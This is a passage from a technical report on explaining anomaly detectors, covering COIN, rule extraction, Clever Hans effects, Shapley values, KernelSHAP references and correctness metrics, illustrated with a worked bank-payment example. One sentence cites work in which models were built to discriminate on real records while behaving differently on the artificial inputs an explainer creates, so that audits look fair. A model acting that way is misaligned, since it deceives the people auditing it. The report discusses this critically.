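importance(m) = Σ (n_c / n) × |w_cm| / g_cm

where the sum runs over the clusters c. Cluster c contains n_c of the n neighbours, w_cm is the weight of feature m in its classifier, and g_cm is the typical gap between neighbouring records along that feature. A given weight therefore counts for more where normal records sit close together.

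Suppose the normal neighbours of the bank's original payment (a = 2, p = −1, h = 1) all lie near a = 1, p = 0 and h = 1. A classifier can separate the payment from them by its amount, its price level or both, but not by its hour, because the neighbours are just as late. COIN would therefore give the hour no importance, although the hour contributed 1 of the 10 points in the bank's score.

Liu and colleagues present these classifiers as local approximations of the detector's boundary. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, 2023) instead calls COIN "data-specific", because it has no access to the detector and relies on its own assumptions. This description is more convincing, because COIN uses only the detector's list of flagged records and would produce the same explanations for any detector that flagged the same ones. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge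 that many boundaries can separate an isolated record from its neighbours almost perfectly. They choose the one with the widest margin, a criterion that does not depend on the detector.

COIN, then, explains the data. The tests fit this reading, since the developers compared COIN's answers with the features that made each record unusual, not with the features a detector had used. On two artificial data sets with planted outlying features, COIN had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94, while the best of three rivals reached 0.84 and 0.80. F1 combines the share of named features that are correct with the share of correct features that are named. On data about Twitter accounts, one rival beat COIN by 0.63 to 0.48, but that test assumed that every original feature was outlying and that the noise features the researchers added were not.

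An explainer of this kind needs a sensible measure of distance between records. Tritscher and colleagues argue that a user who wants good explanations from COIN must in effect build a second, distance-based detector. COIN may therefore perform poorly in applications where such detectors do.

COIN also lets a user supply part of her own definition of an anomaly, which most explainers don't. For example, Twitter spammers can easily raise their follower counts by following each other, but they can't easily reduce the share of their tweets posted by software, because typing takes labour. A user can give the share of automated tweets more weight and specify that she expects it to be high. COIN then gives a lower outlierness score to accounts that are unusual in other ways. In the developers' test, putting more weight on features that are hard to fake improved the ranking of spammers above ordinary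 users. An explainer can therefore partly correct the mismatch between what a detector flags and what the user wants.

Another group of methods searches for the set of features in which a record stands out most. For the bank's payment, a search would return amount and price level together, since their combination is much rarer than either value alone. Like COIN, such a search explains the data, and it works equally well for a record that an auditor supplied. It also returns an answer for an ordinary payment, because some set of features always ranks highest. Liu and colleagues tested one search method that measures how easily a record can be isolated. On their second artificial data set, every feature it named was correct, but it found only 37% of the outlying features because it tended to stop as soon as the record was well isolated.

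### Rules extracted from a trained detector

*Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* extracts rules from the one-class support vector machine, a detector that draws a boundary around the bulk of the training data. One of its methods groups the records that the detector classifies as normal and draws a box around each group. If a box also contains a flagged record, the method splits the group and repeats the process with smaller boxes. Each finished box is a rule, such as "normal if the amount and the price level are each within a given range".

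The researchers require rules to make no errors on the data, even if some records end up without a rule. For the bank's detector, this can leave many normal payments uncovered. At hour h = 1, the detector passes every payment whose amount and price level differ by no more than 2.83. These payments form a diagonal strip when one feature is plotted against the other. A square box centred on the average fits inside that strip only if both features stay within 1.41 of zero. The detector passes 99.5% of normal payments at that hour, but the largest such box covers only 73% of them. Covering the rest takes more and more boxes in the corners, each with its own rule, and an analyst may prefer the formula to forty rules.

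Such rules explain the model rather than the data, though they describe its verdicts and not the calculation behind them. Many extraction methods learn only from the detector's verdicts, so two detectors that flag the same records for different reasons would yield the same rules. The rules resemble COIN in that respect. But unlike COIN's list of features, a rule implies that the detector will pass any new payment inside the box, which anyone with access to the detector can check. The rules also reproduce the detector's mistakes, because the extraction method doesn't use data on which payments were fraudulent. Some versions build the boxes from more than the verdicts, using the support vectors, which are the training records that fix the detector's boundary.

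### Written reasons and root causes

A language model can write a reason for an alarm in at least three settings, and what the sentence explains differs between them.

A language model may put an attribution from another explainer into words. The resulting text explains whatever the attribution explained, provided the model adds nothing to it.

An explanation may describe the data directly. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, present SHAD, a benchmark built from recordings of a cloud storage system. They gave language models plots or summaries of the recordings and asked whether there was an anomaly, which measurement it affected, when it happened, what type it was and how severe it was. There was no separate detector, so the answers could only explain the data.

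Finally, the language model may itself be the detector. Wang and colleagues describe AnomalyGPT, which examines a photograph of a product, decides whether the product has a defect and answers follow-up questions about it. The model produces each answer in a further step, so a plausible description of a scratch is no evidence that the scratch led to the verdict. Such a description should count as an explanation of the data until someone shows that it also describes how the model reached its verdict.

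A root-cause diagnosis goes beyond the model and the data to what happened in the world. The root cause of the bank's alarm might be that a thief copied the card at a petrol pump last Tuesday, and none of the three features records that. In SHAD, the root-cause labels mark only the measurements of the component that the engineers disabled, although a server failure disturbs measurements throughout the system. A detector may well respond to those wider disturbances, and an accurate explanation of the detector would then identify the wrong component. Li and colleagues hope that explanations can help users find root causes, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the explanation itself as the diagnosis.

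### Six ways to sort the methods

Li and colleagues classify methods by six criteria. The last column of the table applies them to COIN.

| Criterion | Options | COIN |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Before, during or after detection | After |
| Scope | The whole model (global) or one record (local) | One record |
| Compatible detectors | Any detector or only certain types | Any |
| Basis of the explanation | Features, example records or both | Both |
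| Technique | Simpler approximate model, altered inputs, reconstruction errors, attention, gradients, causal inference, plots, a readable detector, others | Simpler approximate model |
| Data | Static or streaming; tables, sequences, images, text, video or graphs | Static tables |

The option "before detection" counts as explanation only in a loose sense. It covers methods that choose a few features before any detector runs, because a detector with fewer inputs is easier to understand. But the choice of features doesn't explain why a particular payment raised an alarm. Some methods of reducing the data even make explanation harder. Principal component analysis, for example, replaces the original features with weighted sums of them, and an analyst can do little with an alarm about "0.6 × amount − 0.3 × hour".

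The table also has no row for whether a method explains the model or the data. COIN and SHAP, the software library for attributions, both work after detection, on single records and with any detector, but SHAP may query the detector thousands of times for one explanation, while COIN never queries it. Tritscher and colleagues capture this difference by sorting explainers into four groups by their access to the detector. Methods in the first group use only data. Those in the second query the detector with altered records, those in the third also need its gradients, and those in the fourth are designed for one type of model and use its internal structure. A bank that wants to know whether its detector works as intended should start with the fourth group, or at least avoid the first.

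### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

The field has no settled vocabulary. Li and colleagues use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably because most machine learning researchers do, but they acknowledge that some authors separate them. Broniatowski, for instance, uses "explainability" for a model's ability to describe how it reached its outcome, and "interpretability" for a person's ability to understand something and act on it. Sipple and Youssef make much the same distinction between the algorithm's role and the human's.

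Stanzione and colleagues distinguish explanation from interpretation differently. For them, an explainable detector shows which inputs contributed to the anomaly, and an interpretable one can also describe understandably what the anomaly is and in what context it occurred. For the bank's payment, the explanation would be "amount and price level", and the interpretation would be "an unusually large purchase at a discount shop, possibly of gift cards". They treat interpretation as something a machine can do and test language models on it, whereas Sipple and Youssef assign it mainly to the expert. A firm buying an "interpretable" detector should therefore ask whether the detector produces the interpretation or leaves it to an expert.

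The labels for types of method are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues list some "post-model" methods under the heading "intrinsically interpretable" and note that explainability has no particular definition in video anomaly detection. Explaining anomalies also goes by at least six other names, including "outlier description" and "outlying aspects mining", so a search for "explainable anomaly detection" will miss part of the literature.

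This report uses the word "explanation" throughout and specifies what each one explains, because a detector can find the right records for the wrong reasons.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was actually watching the unintended gestures of the people around it. Researchers now use its name for models that reach correct answers from the wrong features. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from hospital-specific markers, which worked because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

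In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) looked for this fault in three detectors: an autoencoder, kernel density estimation and a deep one-class model. Kernel density estimation scores an image by a smoothed distance to the training images. The deep one-class model passes the image through a neural network and measures the output's distance from a fixed centre. The researchers tested all three on corrupted handwritten digits and on photographs of defective products and materials, where they knew which pixels were anomalous.

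They traced each anomaly score back through the detector to the pixels. Where the score is a squared distance, each pixel's share is its own squared difference. They then computed

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is again the probability of scoring a random defective image above a random normal one. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heat map and a map of the true defect, which is 100% if they match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. Some of the largest differences occurred where detection looked excellent:

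| Images | Detector | Detection accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles | Autoencoder | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Zips | Deep one-class | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 |
| Wood | Kernel density | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |

One bottle, photographed from above, had a large contamination in the centre, but the autoencoder's score came from fine details near the outside. For a zip that had come open, the deep model responded mostly to the border between the fabric and the white background. For a piece of wood with small holes, the density model responded mostly to the grain.

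Li and colleagues describe the Clever Hans effect as the use of spurious correlations in the data, which fits the X-ray case. Kauffmann and colleagues trace it mainly to the structure of the detectors. Take the density model. In images with thousands of pixels, the distances from a new image to the various training images are all nearly the same, and the score is then approximately

score ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant

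where x̄ is the average training image. Wood grain differs from the average image almost everywhere, so it outweighs a few small holes. The autoencoder could rebuild the contamination more easily than some of the normal patterns at the bottle's edge. The deep model's network discards some of the differences between images, and an anomaly may lie in just those differences. More training photographs would not cure any of this.

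A high Clever Hans score doesn't prove that a detector relies on the wrong pixels, because cosine similarity is also low when a heat map covers only part of a defect. Suppose a defect has 100 pixels and a detector relies equally on 10 of them and on nothing else. The cosine similarity is 10 / √(100 × 10) = 32%, so with a detection accuracy of 95% the detector would get a Clever Hans score of 63, about the same as the density model on wood. Tritscher and colleagues make the related point that a detector can recognise an anomaly without using every anomalous feature. A high score is therefore a reason to look at the heat maps, and in the bottle, zip and wood examples the maps do show most of the importance outside the defect.

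The conclusion also depends on the heat maps being faithful to the detectors, because a bad explainer could make a sound detector look like a Clever Hans. A bad explainer seems unlikely to account for the whole effect, since the researchers derived their maps from the detectors' own calculations and found a structural cause for each type of error. But they did not test the detectors under changed conditions, such as a new background behind the zips, so the expected loss of accuracy there is an inference.

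As a partial remedy, Kauffmann and colleagues standardised the three scores and averaged them. The deep model alone detected defects better than the average, but it also had a higher Clever Hans score, and they prefer the average when both measures matter. The average's heat maps overlapped more often with the defects but still matched them fairly poorly.

The contaminated bottle shows why it is risky to merge the three definitions. The autoencoder is meant to find contamination, but it responds to details near the edge. An explainer that describes it accurately will highlight the edge, and will seem to fail when its map is compared with the contamination. An explainer that works from the data alone may highlight the contamination and pass the same comparison, while factory staff go on believing that the detector responds to contamination. Tritscher and colleagues avoided such detectors in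 their comparison of explainers because they could not have told whether a wrong heat map was the fault of the explainer or the detector.

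## How Shapley values divide an anomaly score among features

Removing one feature at a time counts part of the mismatch between amount and price level twice. The Shapley value avoids this. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains of cooperating players. Here the features are the players and the anomaly score is the gain.

### The formula

Suppose the bank starts from a reference payment and switches the features to their observed values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the rise in the score when its turn comes. The rise can depend on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

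φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the share of feature i, and d is the number of features.
- S is a coalition that doesn't include feature i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sum runs over all such coalitions, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the value of the coalition: the score when the features in S have their observed values and the others have reference values.
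- The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. An exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

With the average payment (0, 0, 0) as the reference, the eight coalitions have these values:

| Features at observed values | Record scored | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Amount | (2, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Price level | (0, −1, 0) | 1 |
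| Hour | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Amount, price level | (2, −1, 0) | 9 |
| Amount, hour | (2, 0, 1) | 5 |
| Price level, hour | (0, −1, 1) | 2 |
| All three | (2, −1, 1) | 10 |

For the amount, the formula gives

⅓ × (4 − 0) + ⅙ × (9 − 1) + ⅙ × (5 − 1) + ⅓ × (10 − 2) = 6

The amount adds 4 if it comes before the price level and 8 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the amount's share is 6. The price level adds 1 or 5, so its share is 3. The hour always adds 1. The shares add up to 10.

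The Shapley value is the only rule with all of these properties:

- The shares add up to the score of the record minus the score of the reference.
- Two features that add the same to every coalition get equal shares (symmetry).
- A feature that never changes the score gets nothing (dummy).
- If a score is the sum of two scores, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two (additivity). This is why one can divide (a − p)² and h² separately.

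Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the rule is unique only because it satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity together. For any two of these properties, another rule satisfies both but breaks the third. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, stress a related property called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its share must not fall.

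These properties concern how to divide the coalitions' values, but none determines what those values should be. In Shapley's games, a player can be absent from a coalition, but the bank's detector needs a number for every feature, even those outside the coalition.

### One payment, three explanations

The average payment is a natural reference, but an analyst could just as well compare the flagged payment with an ordinary one of the same size or at the same shop.

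| Reference | Amount | Price level | Hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment (0, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary payment of this size (2, 2, 0) | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Ordinary payment at this shop (−1, −1, 0) | 9 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the amount gets a share of 0 because it equals the reference amount, so switching it doesn't change the score. The price level gets 0 in the third row for the same reason. The shares add up to 10 in every row because the detector gives all three references a score of 0.

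These are all exact Shapley values for the same payment and detector. They don't contradict each other, because each compares the payment with a different reference. The payment scores higher than others of its size because the shop is cheap, and higher than others at this shop because the amount is large. An attribution should always come with its reference, because an analyst who sees only "price level 9, amount 0" might conclude that the amount is fine.

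### KernelSHAP

The number of coalitions doubles with each additional feature, so explainers usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. The best-known method is KernelSHAP, by Lundberg and Lee. It has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions and write each as a row of ones (observed values) and zeros (missing features).
2. For each coalition, fill in the missing features from a set of background records, usually normal ones. Run the detector on each completed record and average the scores. The average is the coalition's value.
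3. Give each coalition the weight (d − 1) / (C × |S| × (d − |S|)), where C is the number of coalitions of that size.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the values from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the regression to match both exactly. With three features, the other six coalitions each have a weight of ⅓. Using (0, 0, 0) as the only background record, the regression returns the correct shares, 6, 3 and 1. But its predictions for four of those six coalitions are off by 2 points. For example, it predicts 6 for the amount alone, where the detector gives 4. A sum of separate shares can't reproduce a score that depends on how two features fit together, even when the shares are exact.

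In *Utilizing XAI Technique to Improve Autoencoder Based Model*, Roshan and Zafar (2021) use a common method to explain network attacks. They run KernelSHAP on an autoencoder's total reconstruction error, with a sample of harmless traffic as the background. Their claim that Shapley values provide the "true contribution" of each feature is too strong, because a different background could have produced different contributions.

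If the bank uses a large sample of normal payments as its background, the shares become 5.5 for the amount, 2.5 for the price level and 0 for the hour. They add up to 8 because the average normal payment already scores 2. The hour's share falls from 1 to 0 because its squared value of 1 equals the average.

### Payments that nobody would make

Filling in missing features from background records ignores how those features correlate with the observed ones. Suppose KernelSHAP keeps a payment's amount of 2 and hour of 1 but takes the price level from random normal payments. Many of the resulting records combine a large amount with a cheap shop. If the features follow bell curves, 20% of the filled-in records score above the bank's threshold of 9, compared with 1.7% of real payments with that amount and hour. The filled-in records score 6 on average, and the real payments score 2.75.

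Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model in which one feature is always the product of two others. Changing only one of the three creates a record unlike any in the training data, and the model's output for that record is weak evidence of how it treats real ones. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on real records but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP creates, so that its explanations look fair.

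The problem is worse for anomaly detection because a good detector should give an unrealistic record a high score, whereas a classifier may give it any output. Tritscher and colleagues demonstrate this with a photograph of a wire mesh in which one wire is bent. Replacing the bent part with the average of the training images leaves a blurred patch, which may be just as anomalous. If it is, the explainer cannot detect that the bent wire is gone.

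An alternative is to fill in the missing features using only normal records that match the observed features. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) calls the results conditional Shapley values and describes them as often more realistic, provided the estimates are accurate. If the hour is independent of the other two features, the values for the bank's payment are 4.4 for the amount, 3.6 for the price level and 0 for the hour.

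But accurate estimates require a model of how the missing features depend on the observed ones, for every coalition. In *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) add that such a model may be unreliable for anomalies, since it has learned from normal records.

Conditional values also depend on which features are in the table. Following an argument by Kumar and colleagues, suppose the bank stores the amount twice, in euros and in dollars. The two columns contain the same information, so they get equal shares of 1.6 each, and the price level gets 4.8. The price level now ranks first, although neither the payment nor its score has changed. If the detector doesn't use the dollar column, that column still gets 1.6, whereas it would get zero with ordinary background filling.

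Researchers disagree about whether an unused feature should ever get a share. Kumar and colleagues describe one group that welcomes it, because it can reveal that a model relies on a proxy for something like race, and another that finds it paradoxical. They call the choice between background filling and conditional values a catch-22. For anomaly detection, the choice depends partly on what the analyst wants explained. Background filling shows how the detector responds, including to records that don't occur, while conditional values mix the detector's response with relationships in the data. A bank checking its detector should probably prefer background filling.

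Dropping redundant features before training might reduce the problem. *I choose you*, a paper on network intrusion detection, notes that explainers often disagree, possibly because features are correlated. It examines whether selecting features first makes the explainers agree more.

### References designed for anomalies

In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain the largest reconstruction errors of individual features rather than dividing the total score. They use KernelSHAP to find which other features led the autoencoder to reconstruct those features badly. A feature contributes to the anomaly if it pushes the reconstructed value away from the true one, and offsets the anomaly if it pushes the reconstructed value closer.

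Their example is a prescription for a large amount of painkillers. The amount is 1 on the autoencoder's scale, but the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. The patient's age (30), his lack of other illnesses and a prescription five days earlier all contribute to the error. His recent car accident offsets the error, since it makes a large amount more plausible. This is more informative than reporting only a large error in the drug amount, because the pharmacist can see which details the amount doesn't fit.

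Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on artificial records in which one feature was the sum of two others. They altered the sum in 5,000 records, and the method identified all three features in all but seven. With a larger background set, it identified them in those seven too. Because an answer counted as correct if it included the three related features, the test didn't measure whether the method can identify which one was altered.

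They also tried KernelSHAP on the total reconstruction error, and the features with the highest Shapley values were mostly those with the highest reconstruction errors. They took this as a reason to trust SHAP, but it could equally justify using the reconstruction errors directly, without computing Shapley values.

#### Looking for the lowest score

Takeishi and Kawahara choose the missing values separately for each coalition. A coalition's value should show how anomalous its features are by themselves, so they give the other features whatever nearby values make the score lowest:

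v(S) = min e(y), subject to y_S = x_S and y ∈ M

Here e is the anomaly score, x is the flagged record, y is a candidate replacement and M is a neighbourhood of x. The condition y_S = x_S means that the features in the coalition keep their observed values. Since it is hard to specify a suitable neighbourhood by hand, in practice they look for the y that minimises

e(y) + (γ / m) × Σ dist(yᵢ, xᵢ), subject to y_S = x_S

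where the sum runs over the m missing features, dist measures how far each has moved, and γ sets the penalty for moving. The coalition's value is the score e at the resulting y, without the penalty.

For the bank's payment, the amount alone has a value of 0, because it would be normal in an expensive shop at an average hour. The price level alone also has a value of 0, but the two together have a value of 9. With a large neighbourhood, the shares are therefore 4.5 for the amount, 4.5 for the price level and 1 for the hour. This split seems the fairest, because neither the amount nor the price level is extreme and only their combination is odd.

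Solving a minimisation for every coalition takes too long with more than about ten features, so Takeishi and Kawahara solve it only for the empty coalition and each single feature, and use averages of those solutions for the larger coalitions. With a small penalty on squared distances, this shortcut raises the hour's share from 1 to 1.15 and leaves the other two equal.

To test the method, they altered one feature in each of many normal records and checked how highly each explainer ranked it. Their measure, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the altered feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Over 24 combinations of data set and detector, the medians were:

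| Method | Median |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, eight cluster centres as background | 0.36 |
| KernelSHAP, eight nearest training records as background | 0.72 |
| Takeishi and Kawahara's method | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement came from using background records close to the anomaly. For real anomalies, which had no known correct explanation, they compared the results with the feature that mattered most to a classifier trained on labelled anomalies. Their method had the same median as a simpler one that only measures how much each feature must change to make the record normal. On a data set with 166 features, it scored between 0.01 and 0.14, depending on the detector. They recommend using several explainers together because none is always best.

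#### The nearest normal record

Sipple and Youssef compare each anomaly with the nearest normal record in a reference set. They draw this set from every cluster of normal data, so it covers, for example, both heating and cooling. The nearest record should give the simplest explanation because fewer or smaller changes separate it from the anomaly.

They then use integrated gradients instead of Shapley values. This method moves in a straight line between the reference x′ and the anomaly x and adds up each feature's effect on the score along the way:

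shareᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where F is the detector's score and t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the anomaly. On the bank's detector, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for any single reference. The nearest payment with a score of 0, measured in a straight line, is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which again gives shares of 4.5, 4.5 and 1.

However, Sipple and Youssef consider city-block distance, the sum of the differences in each feature, equally suitable. By that measure, (0.5, 0.5, 0) is 4 away from the flagged payment, and so are all three references in the earlier table. The rule then permits shares of either 0, 9 and 1 or 9, 0 and 1. Sipple and Youssef regard attributions from equally distant references as valid even when they differ.

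The researchers tested the method on 448 anomalous readings from a light aircraft whose fuel pump partly failed in flight, and on 406 from an office ventilation device with a faulty temperature sensor. Technicians marked the features relevant to each fault, and the researchers split the attribution equally among those features. The attribution error is the average absolute difference between the share an explainer assigns to a feature and this reference share. The comparison included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the detector's scores for altered copies of a record.

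| Data | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 16 features | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% |
| Ventilation, 12 features | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% |

Integrated gradients did best on both, but these errors are larger than they look. Giving every feature a share of zero would produce an error of 1/16 (6.3%) on the aircraft data and 1/12 (8.3%) on the ventilation data. If an explainer's shares are positive and add up to 100%, an error of 6.0% or 7.5% means that nearly half of the total would have to move to other features to match the technicians' division. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from integrated gradients and how much from the nearby reference.

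#### No reference works everywhere

Tritscher and colleagues ran the same explainer, SHAP, with four different references, which makes the effect of the reference easier to see. They tested it on 86 fraud cases in simulated company accounts and on the photographs of wire mesh. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that a truly anomalous feature got a higher share than a normal one, so 50 is no better than chance.

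| Reference | Accounts | Wire mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training data | 74.4 | 64.5 |
| Zeros | 82.1 | 67.8 |
| Nearest normal record | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Lowest score nearby (Takeishi and Kawahara) | 88.6 | 57.7 |

Using the nearest normal record worked worst on the accounts, although nearby records had worked well for Takeishi and Kawahara and for Sipple and Youssef. Searching for the lowest score worked best on the accounts and worst on the photographs. In the photographs, the search often exploited a weakness in the detector instead of finding a normal mesh. It made tiny changes that caused the detector to accept the image as normal, although the bent wire was still plainly visible.

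In network intrusion detection, too, default settings and common references don't carry over from one detector to another, so a firm that changes its detector should retest its choice of reference.

Newer work tries to make the replacements more realistic. In 2024, the University of Würzburg's Data Science Chair presented a method that fills in missing features with diffusion models. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background records from a context similar to the anomaly's. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces a suspicious part of a recording with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, but it does this to test explanations, not to compute Shapley values. All three approaches should produce fewer impossible records, but the analyst still has to decide which normal record is the right comparison.

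### Exact values can still mislead

Some critics would object to Shapley values even if the estimates were better and the replacements more realistic. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) studies a case in which everything can be computed exactly. An attacker alters the readings of some sensors, and the analyst wants to know which ones. The value of a coalition is −log p, where p is the probability density of its sensors' readings under normal conditions, so no replacement values are needed.

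If the sensors are independent, their densities multiply and the logarithms add, so a given sensor adds the same amount to every coalition it joins. Its Shapley value is then −log p for that sensor alone, which can be computed without averaging over coalitions.

The result is worse when sensors are correlated. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and altered only the second. As the alteration grew, the probability that the Shapley test also flagged the first sensor as compromised approached 1. A test of only the first sensor's reading had the same modest false-alarm rate regardless of the size of the alteration.

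When the first sensor reads exactly its average, its share of the score is, apart from a constant, half the squared correlation, or 0.8² / 2 = 32%. The score grows with the square of the alteration, so 32% of it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

An analyst could rank the sensors instead of applying a threshold to each, and the altered sensor, which gets the other 68%, would come first. Testing each sensor separately also has a weakness, because it misses cases like the bank's payment, where no single value is extreme. Still, many users would read a large share as evidence that something is wrong with that feature, even though nothing is wrong with it in this case.

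Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a more general objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features that guarantee a model's verdict whatever the other features are. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can have a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions (those with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs) with any number of variables.

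The bank's detector can produce the same pattern. If the earlier payment with a = 1.6 and p = −1.6 is moved to h = 2.9, its mismatch still contributes 10.24, which guarantees an alarm at any hour. The hour contributes 8.41, which is below the threshold, and no smallest set includes it, so it is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. With the average payment as the reference, however, the hour gets the largest share, 8.41, compared with 5.12 each for the amount and the price level.

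This objection is less damaging for anomaly scores than for verdicts. The hour did add 8.41 points to the score, and an analyst would want to know that the payment came at a very unusual time. But the Shapley value doesn't explain why the score exceeded the threshold. An analyst who asks why the payment raised an alarm may want Huang and Marques-Silva's relevance, which does explain that.

*WeightedSHAP* (2022) changes the weights that the Shapley average gives to coalitions, and the features it selects reproduce a model's predictions more accurately than those with the highest Shapley values. The Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies all of its defining properties, so any such change gives up at least one of them. New weights also cannot correct an unsuitable reference. If the reference is an ordinary payment of the same size, the amount adds nothing to any coalition, so its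 share is zero under every weighting.

Frye and colleagues propose averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If customers first choose a shop and then decide how much to spend, the price level always comes before the amount. With the average payment as the reference, the shares are then 8 for the amount, 1 for the price level and 1 for the hour. The method can use partial causal knowledge, but Kumar and colleagues, who discuss this proposal, consider it a serious limitation that the results depend so heavily on that knowledge. They advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. A comparison with a named, realistic payment can be such a setting if the analyst wants to know what separates the two scores and doesn't treat the answer as the cause of the anomaly.

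## Correctness: does the explanation name the real cause?

An explanation is correct if it matches the real cause of the anomaly. The cause of the bank's alarm might be a thief with a copied card, or a clerk who entered the wrong price level for the shop. The bank may never find out which, so researchers test explainers on anomalies whose causes they already know.

### Where known causes come from

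The easiest way to test correctness is to plant anomalies by shifting some features and recording which ones. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) does this with one, two or three shifted features per anomaly. The researchers counted how often the features with the largest attributions were exactly the shifted ones, and their detector's built-in attributions did well regardless of the number of features in the data. But they always took as many top features as they had shifted, a number that an analyst investigating a new alarm doesn't know.

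Even a planted cause may be impossible to recover. Suppose a tester takes an ordinary payment with a = −1, p = −1 and h = 1 and raises the amount to 2, producing the bank's flagged payment. A second tester starts from a = 2, p = 2 and h = 1, lowers the price level to −1, and gets the same payment. The right answer is the amount in the first test and the price level in the second, but an explainer that sees only the finished record must give the same answer in both.

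An explainer can at best pick the feature that was more likely altered. If testers overwrite the two features equally often, with new values spread evenly over a wide range, the amount is the altered feature in 82% of such cases, because a price level of −1 is about 4.5 times as common as an amount of 2. Even a perfect explainer would therefore be wrong in about 18% of them.

Another method is for engineers to break something in a running system. They know what they broke, and the fault spreads as a real one would.

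People can also mark the causes by hand. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, annotators marked the anomalous stretches of sound recordings. Explanations from a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a recording, matched these marks better than those from an ordinary autoencoder, although the masked model was slightly worse at detecting anomalies.

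Because marking by hand is slow, *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026) replaces the manual explanations from an earlier study of company accounts with automatically generated ones, which it calls a "silver standard". This allows a much larger test, but agreement with such a standard may only show that two algorithms work in similar ways.

Some tests require less than a list of features. For the image detector that counts parts, Li and colleagues checked whether the explanation correctly classified the defect as logical, such as a missing part, or structural, such as a scratch. It did for 73.8% of anomalies on average, whereas guessing between the two types could get about half right. They present this result as evidence of faithfulness, but it measures correctness, because they compared the explanation with the true type of defect and not with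 the detector's calculation.

### Scoring a ranking of features

Once testers have an answer key, they need to compare it with an attribution. Three measures are common:

- **Area under the ROC curve.** This is the measure from the earlier comparison of SHAP references: the probability that an anomalous feature has a larger share than a normal one.
- **Cosine similarity.** The key is a list with 1 for each anomalous feature and 0 for each normal one. The measure multiplies each share by its entry in the key, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of its sum of squares.
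- **NDCG** (normalised discounted cumulative gain). An anomalous feature in place r of the ranking earns 1 / log₂(r + 1) points. The total is then divided by the highest total possible.

Suppose the key for the bank's payment contains the amount and the price level. The three Shapley attributions from the previous section then score as follows:

| Reference | Amount, price level, hour | ROC area | Cosine | NDCG |
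|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | 6, 3, 1 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Ordinary payment of this size | 0, 9, 1 | 50% | 70% | 92% |
| Ordinary payment at this shop | 9, 0, 1 | 50% | 70% | 92% |

In the second row, the ranking is price level, hour, amount. The anomalous features are in places 1 and 3, so the ranking scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 out of a possible 1.63, or 92%. This overstates how good the ranking is, because even the worst possible order of these three features scores 69%.

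If the key contains only the price level, the ROC areas of the three attributions become 50%, 100% and 0%. All three attributions are exact, so a correctness test partly measures whether the explainer's reference happens to suit the key.

### Exathlon

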